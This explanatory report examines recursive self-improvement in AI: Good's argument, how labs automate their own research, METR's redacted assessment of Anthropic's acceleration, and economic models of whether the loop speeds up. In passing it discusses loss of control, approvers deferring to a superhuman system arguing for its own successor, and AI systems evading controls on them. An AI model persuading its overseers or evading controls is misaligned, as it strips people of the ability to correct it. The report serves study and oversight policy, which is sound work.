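# Can recursive self-improvement be done safely, and who should decide if a lab reaches it?

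## What is recursive self-improvement, and what would count as reaching it?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems design and build more capable AI systems, called their successors, which then do the same. The idea dates from the 1960s and stayed theoretical for half a century, but in 2026 companies are planning businesses around it. The frontier labs (the companies that develop the most capable AI systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) are handing more and more of their own research to AI. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) names four start-ups in the field, including one called Recursive.

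Speed is the main attraction of RSI and the source of much of its danger. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use "intelligence explosion" for an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of AI progress into months or less. They think it could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, but could also lead to loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. RSI is a process that might lead to an intelligence explosion or might fizzle out, though writers often conflate the two.

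### Good's argument

The classic case for expecting an explosion comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. The reasoning, with its steps written out, goes like this:

1. Suppose people build an ultraintelligent machine.
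2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine is better at it than the people who designed it.
3. It can therefore design a better machine than they did, which means a machine better than itself.
4. The same holds for the new machine, and for the one after that.
5. Machine intelligence therefore climbs in an "intelligence explosion" and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good left the fourth step implicit. Ord (2026) makes it explicit in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, where a first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before.

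Good's argument is hard to fault, but it shows only that machines would keep improving, not how fast. Each machine might improve on the last by a smaller margin, or take longer to build, in which case progress would be gradual rather than explosive. Turning a design into a working machine also takes chips, electricity and trial runs. However, the loop doesn't require a machine as broadly capable as Good assumed. A system that was excellent at AI research and mediocre at everything else could still start it.

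Good wanted the machine built soon because he believed human survival depended on it. But he wrote that it would be "the last invention that man need ever make" only if it were docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*).

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote from 2001 about a "seed AI" that would improve its own ability to improve, as well as its performance on particular tasks. Jürgen Schmidhuber gave the idea its strictest form in the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is beneficial. In both versions, a single program edits itself. The labs instead train each new model much as they trained the last one, with AI doing a growing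 share of the work.

### How labs build a model, and where AI comes in

A frontier model is a very large artificial neural network, as Good guessed, and its abilities come mostly from training on data. Building one starts with ideas, such as a change to the network's structure, a new source of training data, or a cheaper way to train. Someone turns the idea into code and tries it on a small scale, because a full-scale trial is expensive. Many ideas fail at this stage, and those that work go into a big training run, which can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Further training then shapes how the model behaves, and staff test what it can do and whether it is safe to use.

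Each of these stages uses compute, the hardware and processing time needed to train, test and run AI systems. Once a model works, the lab can use it internally before releasing it, or without ever doing so. This is called internal deployment, and it matters for RSI because the model that helps build the next one does so inside the company. Chan and colleagues warn that a lab could automate much of its research without outsiders noticing.

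Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, divides the human work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting results, picking what to try next). AI has taken on more of the engineering than of the research, though it also runs experiments well once somebody has specified them. People are still better at judging which problems matter, which results to trust, and when to abandon an approach, which researchers call taste.

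Conitzer, a computer scientist outside the labs, tried a small version of the whole job. Given a single prompt with almost no detail, a commercial AI system trained a small language model from scratch. When Conitzer asked for improvements, it devised and tested several, with some success. The resulting model was poor, as expected with so little compute. The experiment shows that AI can carry out many of the steps unaided, but not that it can build something better than itself, which RSI requires.

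Most current discussion is about improving software alone, meaning algorithms, data and training methods. Chips can improve through the same kind of loop, but more slowly, because factories take years to build. A lab can use an improved model to work on the next one almost immediately.

### Four things that share the name

In its weakest sense, "self-improvement" means that an AI refines its output against a fixed external test. For example, a model writes a program, runs tests, reads the error messages and tries again. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call this bounded self-refinement. They sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that nearly all study it. It is bounded because the system cannot change the evaluator, their word for whatever scores the result, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a human rater. Improvement therefore has a fixed meaning,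 and people can measure it. In open-ended self-improvement, the system also revises the standard for what counts as improvement, and nothing outside the system keeps that standard fixed.

Chen and colleagues treat this distinction as separate from whether a human is watching. A person may review every change, audit the results of a process that mostly runs itself, or be absent. A loop with nobody in it can still be bounded. One system in their survey carried out AI model development from end to end, but people had set its objective and the range of options it could search. They acknowledge that their sample misses some work because it contains only what researchers published, and the most advanced work happens in labs that publish selectively.

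The other three meanings concern who does the research, and Anthropic's essay describes a possible future for each. In the mildest, AI's role remains largely limited to assisting human researchers. Progress in AI stalls, perhaps because adding compute and data does not produce good judgement, or because chips or electricity run short, and the world spends the following years adapting to roughly the tools it already has. Anthropic includes this future for completeness but considers it unlikely, because no ability it can measure has yet levelled off. Anthropic has reasons to favour that view, since its business depends on continued progress, but it does take the possible causes of a stall seriously.

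In the second future, AI does most of the research, while people set the directions and judge the results. Anthropic thinks the field is probably heading here. A company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or more. The work left to people would then limit the pace. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the parts of a process that have not been sped up limit how fast the whole can go. Anthropic has already run into this, since its AI systems produce code faster than its staff can review it. Many sceptics of RSI do not dispute this scenario. Chen and colleagues discuss the theoretical objections to runaway self-improvement in detail, and point out that none of these objections limits what AI can achieve while people still choose the goals.

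The third future is full RSI, in which no step of building the successor needs human work. The pace would then depend on compute and how quickly AI systems find more efficient methods. People would shift to oversight, including monitoring what AI systems do and, where possible, how they reason, to catch bad behaviour. In this future, Anthropic is least certain about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend and value even when nobody is observing it. Well-aligned models might solve problems that human researchers have been unable to solve, or the small faults in today's models might grow with each generation until nobody understands them well enough to correct them.

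Because the term covers all this, people can seem to contradict each other without disagreeing about any fact. In mid-2026 Anthropic wrote of full RSI that "we are not there yet", while OpenAI, as *RSI Is the New AGI* reports, saw "early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in today's systems". Both statements can be true. Ord deliberately uses the term for everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and by that standard RSI began some time ago.

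### What is the "self"?

The "self" in the phrase is also misleading. A footnote in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that it means only that the process feeds back into itself, and that "recursive auto-improvement" would do as well. The loop does not have to run through a single program, either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes it as an arrangement that can include many AI agents, human staff, automated tests and a great deal of hardware, so anyone who claims "autonomous" self-improvement should specify where humans are involved and how much they do.

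Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" refers to. The question matters because a system needs a signal to improve, and whether the source of that signal counts as part of the system depends on where one draws the system's boundary. AI agents today are mostly copies with the same training. Salvaggio argues that if they were sealed off together, they would amplify their own output, like a microphone held up to its own loudspeaker. Salvaggio cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 that gave AI agents the research questions behind unpublished papers and had the papers' human authors grade the results. The agents managed the engineering but did badly at choosing hypotheses and at recognising that an approach had failed.

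The microphone comparison fits a model that trains only on its own output, with no outside signal. According to some of the theory that Chen and colleagues review, such a model tends to get worse. A lab's loop does have an outside signal, because when an AI system changes a training method and runs the experiment, the result shows whether the change helped. The objection is stronger when applied to choosing what to investigate, which has no such quick test. The experiment Salvaggio cites is evidence that the models of mid-2026 were weak at this, but not of how long the weakness will last.

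### Why there may be no moment of arrival

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a research project launched in August 2026, predicts an accumulation of improvements in models, in the tools around them and in the software that coordinates groups of agents, rather than a single breakthrough. Scribner's term "RSI threshold", by contrast, suggests a line that a lab crosses on a particular day. The initiative also says that experts have not agreed which signals should prompt closer monitoring, joint action or a pause.

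Even full RSI has an unclear boundary, because AI might do all the work while people only supply more hardware or approve each proposed step. Conitzer raises this case and worries that the approvers may stop understanding what they approve, and continue because the AI argues that it is safe. Conitzer compares them to a judge deciding on bail who sees that an opaque program has labelled the defendant high-risk. Few judges will overrule the program, and a superhuman system arguing for its own successor would be even harder to refuse. A lab could keep a person in the process, and so formally fall short of full RSI, months after giving up any real control.

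This is a practical problem for anyone writing a rule. A law that used Ord's broad definition would apply to every frontier lab today. A law that used Anthropic's, an AI capable of "fully autonomously" developing its successor, might not take effect until such an AI already existed. A workable rule needs a threshold in between, a measured or expected level of capability or speed that triggers set duties. Chan and colleagues suggest some quantities to watch, such as the share of research contributions that come from AI and the pace at which algorithms become more efficient. Legislators have started to face this problem. According to the office of its sponsor, Rep. Whitesides, a U.S. House bill called the *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) would track AI self-improvement through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. Staff at the agency would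 then have to decide which quantities to count as signs of self-improvement.

Conitzer saw that even like-minded people can disagree widely about when to proceed with RSI. At an event held by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI in October 2026, his working group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to do so. One person declined to take part because they couldn't imagine any reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions. Some were concrete, such as fixing weaknesses in cybersecurity first. Others required a deep understanding of how to align more advanced systems with the good of humanity. One required an assurance that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes, which Conitzer does not think was a joke.

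The group soon noticed that its members meant different things by RSI. Conitzer believes the bigger problem was that they also pictured different results. Some imagined a much stronger version of today's AI, still mostly confined to computers. Others imagined AI that runs factories and robots in ways people could follow. The third possibility was AI whose thinking people could not follow at all, so that asking our opinion would be like asking a dog which country to move to. Secure computer networks are a sensible precaution against the first outcome but do very little about the third. Conitzer adds that Anthropic's essay, in which everyday life keeps changing at the pace of drug trials and elections, does not seem to describe the third outcome and may not even describe the second.

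Conitzer also observes that there may never be a single point at which someone decides to start RSI, unless people draw a clear red line in advance. Without one, a lab could reach full RSI through a long series of internal decisions that each looked reasonable and that nobody outside had a chance to question. People therefore need to work out beforehand whether RSI can be done safely and who should decide whether a lab goes ahead.

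## How close are the labs, and how can outsiders tell?

No lab had reported full recursive self-improvement by December 2026. At Anthropic and OpenAI, AI writes much of the code and runs a growing share of the experiments, but people still choose the problems and judge the results. Anthropic's models appear to be improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably because AI is helping to build them. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from the companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has done the most thorough outside check, but it had to leave out most of the evidence its staff found most informative.

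### What is eight times as much code worth?

In May 2026, Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its shared codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding tool, Claude Code. The estimate is rough but probably low, because the company cannot trace every line Claude wrote, and some of the other lines come from automatic tools rather than people.

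Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Its essay is inconsistent about the baseline, giving it as 2021 to 2025 in one place and 2024 in another. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, so the choice among those years makes little difference, but it was already rising in 2025. More seriously, lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and Anthropic concedes that the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

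Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out how much research the extra code is worth, and reached a result that some METR colleagues dispute. Kwa treated a researcher's output as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. In the simplest version, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas function,

output = code^a × other work^(1 − a),

where a is the share of working time that coding took before AI. If AI does nothing for the other work and code rises eightfold, output rises by 8^a. For researchers who used to spend half their time on code, a is 0.5, and output rises by the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times.

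This assumes that extra code has some value even without a matching increase in the thinking behind it. If it had none, researchers who once spent half their time coding would have no use for more than twice as much code, because even instant coding could at most double their other work. An eightfold rise in code rules out that possibility, unless people are writing a lot of code for no good reason.

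Line counts may well overstate the real increase in output. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI as when they could not, though this range comes from only ten people. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.8 leaves a real increase of about 4.4 times, and a speed-up of 2.1. Nate Rush, one of the colleagues who disagreed, suggested that AI might make code 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. By Kwa's formula, the speed-up would then be only about 1.6.

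Kwa settled on a speedup of roughly 2.5 times for researchers, which seems reasonable for mid-2026, though the true figure could easily be 1.5 or 3.5. AI progress as a whole speeds up less, because experiments also need compute, which coding agents don't supply. By one conversion that Kwa uses, researchers who work 2.8 times as fast would make the whole research process about 1.8 times as fast.

### Running experiments and choosing them

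Each time Anthropic releases a model, it tests how much the model can speed up code that trains a small AI model. The code must still pass fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

The comparison between models is sound because they all do the same task. But Anthropic does not get a 52-fold speed-up in its real training runs, and it warns that the number depends on how much the starting code can be improved. The exercise also has a fixed goal and an automatic score, so it covers the part of research where AI was already strongest.

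To test models' judgement, Anthropic reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It chose the model's idea 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

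These were moments when the person had chosen badly. Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. Neither number is an overall score, which would depend on how often researchers choose badly. If half of their decisions were detours like those in the sample, Mythos Preview's suggestion would be better about 42% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is more useful than either level, though it depends on one Claude model judging others.

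A fairer test would give models and researchers the same open questions from the start. A single coding agent could run all the experiments they designed, so a model could not do well merely by being a better programmer.

Even so, Anthropic's result is an early sign that AI could develop research taste. It seems to conflict with the experiment Salvaggio cites, in which agents from mid-2026 were bad at choosing hypotheses. Both results could be right, because a researcher had already chosen the problem in Anthropic's sessions, and finding a good next step on a given problem is easier than finding a good problem.

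Anthropic also tracks how often Claude completes a coding session successfully without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The 76% figure isn't fully reliable, because another Claude model judges which sessions succeeded and the mix of tasks changes over time, but only a large distortion could explain the whole rise.

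### Can researchers tell how much AI helps them?

In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, with good reason. Developers in METR's early-2025 trial believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Anthropic's February risk report used an earlier staff survey, which METR (2026) criticised for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk.

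But that trial used AI tools from early 2025, and it has become hard to run a good replacement. When METR (2026) tried a newer version, between 30% and 50% of the developers it surveyed said they were keeping some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. The study therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks the speed-up it measured is probably too low. Surveys seem to overstate the speed-up and trials seem to understate it, with a wide range between the two.

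### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and it announced on time that it had done so, based on its own measurements. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is much harder. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) says that system could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

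By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every human workday. Kahn calls this three days of research output, but OpenAI was counting effort, and a day of an agent's effort may achieve less than a day of a person's. People still stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and researchers gave agents very little of the high-level planning.

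Use of the agents also varied among researchers. The median researcher spent more than $600 a day on computing for the agents, while those at the 90th percentile spent more than $7,000. Anthropic's eightfold figure might hide a similar spread. Kwa points out that it is total code divided by the number of contributors, so it may not describe the typical contributor.

In November, OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier". Udinmwen (2026) gives some of its numbers in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running models after training). A lab whose agents are this uneven can speed up a lot and still be some way from full RSI, because people have to do whatever the agents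 cannot.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

All of these figures come from companies measuring themselves. METR's assessment is different because its staff, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, examined Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about 15 interviews and looked at benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models for the work. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

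The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR found that this number has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's overall estimate, based partly on evidence it could not publish, is that capabilities on well-specified tasks are improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Other ways of analysing the index gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9.

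The spread arises partly because analysts must choose where the old trend ends. When Anthropic did a similar calculation for Mythos Preview in April 2026, it found that growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9, if the break came at Claude Opus 4.5. If the break came at the next Opus model, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of more than 4. METR had several more months of data, which helps, but a year is still a short period for measuring a change of trend.

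The estimate drops to 1.4 when models from all developers are included, and METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores, in which case the company's recent progress looks faster than it was. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's trend the better guide. Public evidence does not show which explanation is right, so the lower figure deserves some weight.

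Unreleased models strengthen the case that progress is accelerating. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks one could argue from public models alone that there was a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no change in the underlying rate. Including the newer internal models makes that hard to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Anyone who tests only released models will therefore tend to notice an acceleration late.

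METR is confident that growth in training compute, which also makes models improve faster, does not explain the acceleration. It is less sure how much AI contributed, but guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up and that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

The greatest weakness of benchmarks is that they consist mostly of tasks with clear answers. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's own warning that the speed-up might not extend to "messy" work that is hard to define or grade. METR also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Anthropic's researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life" there, but outsiders cannot check this suggestive evidence.

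### How fast are the researchers working?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The argument goes like this:

1. Models improve through better methods and through more training compute. If the growth of compute has not changed, methods must be improving more than twice as fast to double the total, perhaps 2 to 3 times after allowing for uncertainty.
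2. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the improvement, which makes 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need still more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra's final guess is about 10 times.

Anthropic staff say informally that they get about 12 times as much done with internal models, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's estimate of 10. This is weaker support than it seems, because people have judged their own speed-ups badly before. Cotra's figure is also far above Kwa's 2.5, partly because Kwa used data from the spring and counted only help with coding. But the squaring in step 2 also magnifies any error in the starting number. Squaring 2 gives 4, while squaring METR's lower estimate of 1.4 gives only about 2. Cotra acknowledges that the true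 figure could be substantially higher or lower. Her 10 is best read as what METR's headline estimate would imply, not as a separate measurement that confirms it.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's text, but METR could disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details could help its competitors move faster.

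This is a plausible reason, and METR could still state its main conclusions freely. But readers cannot check how METR reached them. Cotra says the redactions include METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI, and Mowshowitz says they include its analysis of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own staff did not entirely agree. The redacted evidence therefore supports the estimate of about 2 only for readers who trust METR, and others are left with the index and its range of 1.1 to 2.9.

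Companies have a motive to exaggerate. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's assessment came out, and investors might pay more for a company whose product improves itself. In this case, though, Anthropic's public statements had understated how much AI was speeding up its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

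Anthropic also had a reason to keep the number below 2, because its safety policy attaches consequences to a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a large acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it. METR relies on the labs for access, which could make it reluctant to offend them, but that reluctance would not obviously push its estimates up.

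### What would outsiders need to see?

Outsiders can test released models and read what the companies publish, but they cannot see the unreleased models that do much of the labs' work, how a lab divides its compute, or how often people overrule the AI. *TIME* covered one report that tries to fill this gap, calling it a rare look at how the companies are working towards self-improving AI (Perrigo, 2026, *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*).

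Lines of code and benchmark scores are poor indicators by themselves, but labs already hold better data. One useful measure compares a lab's spending on running AI agents with its spending on researchers' pay. If AI is taking over the work, spending on agents should grow much faster. OpenAI's November report includes a measure of this kind, along with figures on how researchers allocate their time. Data on time use would also help settle the argument over Kwa's estimate. If coding takes about the same share of a researcher's day as it did before AI, the simple formula is probably close. If the share has fallen sharply, researchers have moved on to other bottlenecks, and the extra code is worth less than it seems. A lab could check whether new code is wordier than old code by having an AI strip every unnecessary line from samples of both, then comparing what is left.

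How often agents need human help is another good indicator, provided that labs measure it the same way each time. OpenAI's public figures cannot yet be used to work out a trend because they measure different things. The September figure is the share of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks that needed help, and the November figure is the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finished without help.

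None of this would show whether a faster lab is also safe. To judge that, outsiders would need to know whether safety research is speeding up as much as the lab's other research, how much of the AI's work people still review, and how many times AI systems have evaded the controls on them. A company might report this voluntarily or because a law required it. Either way, somebody independent should check the numbers, since a lab has a reason to make a figure look good if it knows outsiders are watching it.

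Repeating METR's assessment at a second lab would be the most useful next step. With internal data from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, METR could find out whether 1.4 or 1.9 is closer to the truth, and whether the acceleration extends beyond Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that he supported having independent evaluators with employee-level access.

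## Would the loop speed up or run out of steam?

The doubling of Anthropic's pace could be a one-off gain, or the start of a process in which each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Published estimates put AI research close to the line between speeding up and slowing down, with margins of error wide enough to allow either. Even a loop that eventually slowed down could first produce several years of progress in one or two years.

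### A workforce made of software

A lab can only hire researchers so fast, but once an AI system can do a researcher's job, the lab can run as many copies as its compute allows. Chan and colleagues estimate how many copies OpenAI could run. The company can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that language models produce) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which is a working day for a person. That works out to 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way, compared with the thousands of people frontier labs employ. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need about as much compute to run as today's systems, which may be wrong.

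These researchers would then work on the software they run on. They could make it more efficient, so the same chips can run more copies, or more capable, so each copy does better work. Either way, they would get more research done without new chips and could improve the software further.

Each discovery usually takes more work than the last, which holds the loop back. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives examples of easy gains that labs have already made and can't repeat, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

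### The number that decides it

Economists describe this contest with a formula they first used for innovation in general. If A is the quality of the software and L is the amount of research labour, then

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 0.5, a lab needs four times the labour to double the pace, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the pace that a given workforce can manage.

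After full automation, L rises in proportion to A, because software that is twice as good supplies twice as much labour from the same chips. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β). Researchers usually compare λ and β using the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. As software improves, the growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r is exactly 1, and falls if r is below 1.

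If β is 1 and r is 1.5, each doubling of A multiplies the pace by 2^0.5, or about 1.41. If the first doubling takes 6 months, the second takes 4.2, the third takes 3, and so on. These times add up to only about 20 months, even if the doublings go on forever. Infinite progress in 20 months is impossible, so the formula must stop working before then and can only be a guide to the early doublings.

If r is 0.7 instead, each doubling slows the pace to 81% of its previous value, so the second doubling takes 7.4 months and the third takes 9.1.

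A loop that slows down can still be fast. Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that automating AI research would make progress much faster even if it never accelerated afterwards. Suppose full automation makes research ten times as fast overnight, and r is 0.7. The first doubling then takes about 18 days. The pace returns to its old level after 11 doublings, which take about 23 months instead of the five and a half years they would have taken at the old pace.

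### What is r?

In 2025, Ho and Whitfill estimated r from the history of three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. They measured labour by counting the people who had published papers in each area, and quality by training efficiency, meaning how little compute it takes to train a model to a given standard. The uncertainty is large, and for two of the three areas the 90% interval includes values below 1.

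Tadepalli's newer estimate is based mainly on the fall in compute needed to run a model of a given standard. This is more directly relevant, because the less compute a model needs, the more AI researchers a lab can run. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) covers several kinds of software and has its best data on computer chess, where the estimate of r is below 1.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
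|---|---|---|---|
| Language models (training) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models (mainly running) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | *Estimating Idea Production* |

Some of these figures are probably too high. Compute grew rapidly over the same years, and some software improvements, such as the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), only help at large scale. Some of the gains attributed to software may therefore have needed more chips, and a lab with fixed compute would not get those gains. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and including them would raise r.

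The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research effort. *Estimating Idea Production* warns that this probably overstates r substantially for chess. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 uses the same method, dividing efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by lab staff growth of 0.86, both on a logarithmic scale. If that estimate is too high by a tenth, the true r is below 1.

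Even if we knew r, we wouldn't know how fast progress would accelerate, because that depends on the difference between λ and β. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they calculate that progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, while Tadepalli and Ord both assume λ cannot exceed 1. If λ and β were both halved, r would stay the same, but the time to reach that tenfold pace would rise from 17 months to about 32.

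### What could hold the loop back?

The formula includes only labour and ideas. Four other things could slow the loop down, but there is little evidence on any of them.

**Compute for experiments.** Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and by one estimate OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and other work besides final training runs. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute, and their estimates range from well to not at all. The answer depends largely on whether small experiments show what will work in a very large model. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. Better algorithms would not solve this by themselves, since they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same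 proportion.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls these findings inconclusive. It suggests an easy way to learn more: ask research managers how much faster they would go with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Anthropic's recent progress also helps a little. Its pace roughly doubled although its training compute was not growing any faster, which Davidson takes as evidence against the most extreme bottleneck. He still finds it plausible that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

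Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, labs have worked around this by letting models attempt problems and learn from automatic checks. This works fairly well for AI research too, but less well for biology, where experiments on living things are slow and expensive. A shortage of data might therefore allow the loop to continue but limit the fields in which it produces progress. Cunningham and colleagues model this case, in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms while its usefulness in the wider economy grows much more slowly.

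If people still have to do the tasks that are hard to automate, their work eventually determines how fast the loop runs. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek showed in July 2026 that an explosion is possible in theory despite such tasks, provided that automation spreads fast enough through both software and hardware research. They did not have data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

Tadepalli tries to fill part of this gap with a model in which AI research is never fully automated. AI has to improve in two ways. It must take over a growing share of research tasks, or people become the bottleneck. It must also get more work out of each chip, or the lab just spreads the same computing power over more tasks. Each kind of improvement has its own version of r, and both must be above 1 for the loop to speed up. The estimate for efficiency is the 1.07 in the table, and the estimate for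 the share of tasks is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

Tadepalli bases the second number on METR's measure of the task length, in working time for a skilled person, at which a model fails half the time. Tadepalli assumes that each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the work still left to people. This treats longer tasks as harder to automate. But deciding whether to trust a surprising result may take a researcher ten minutes and still be harder to automate than a week of coding. If so, 3.45 is too high.

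Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and an explosion occurred in 49% of them. He warns against reading this figure as a probability, and the model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training. Efficiency was the weaker of the two requirements in 80% of the simulations, so better data on efficiency would narrow the uncertainty more than better data on anything else in the model.

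Uneven automation could also make progress come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity. AI can make that code at most twice as fast, and progress then slows until AI becomes good at improving something else.

A big training run takes months, and a lab can't simply skip them, however good its researchers are. Labs can keep improving a model they have already trained or find ways to train the next one faster, but nobody knows how much either will help.

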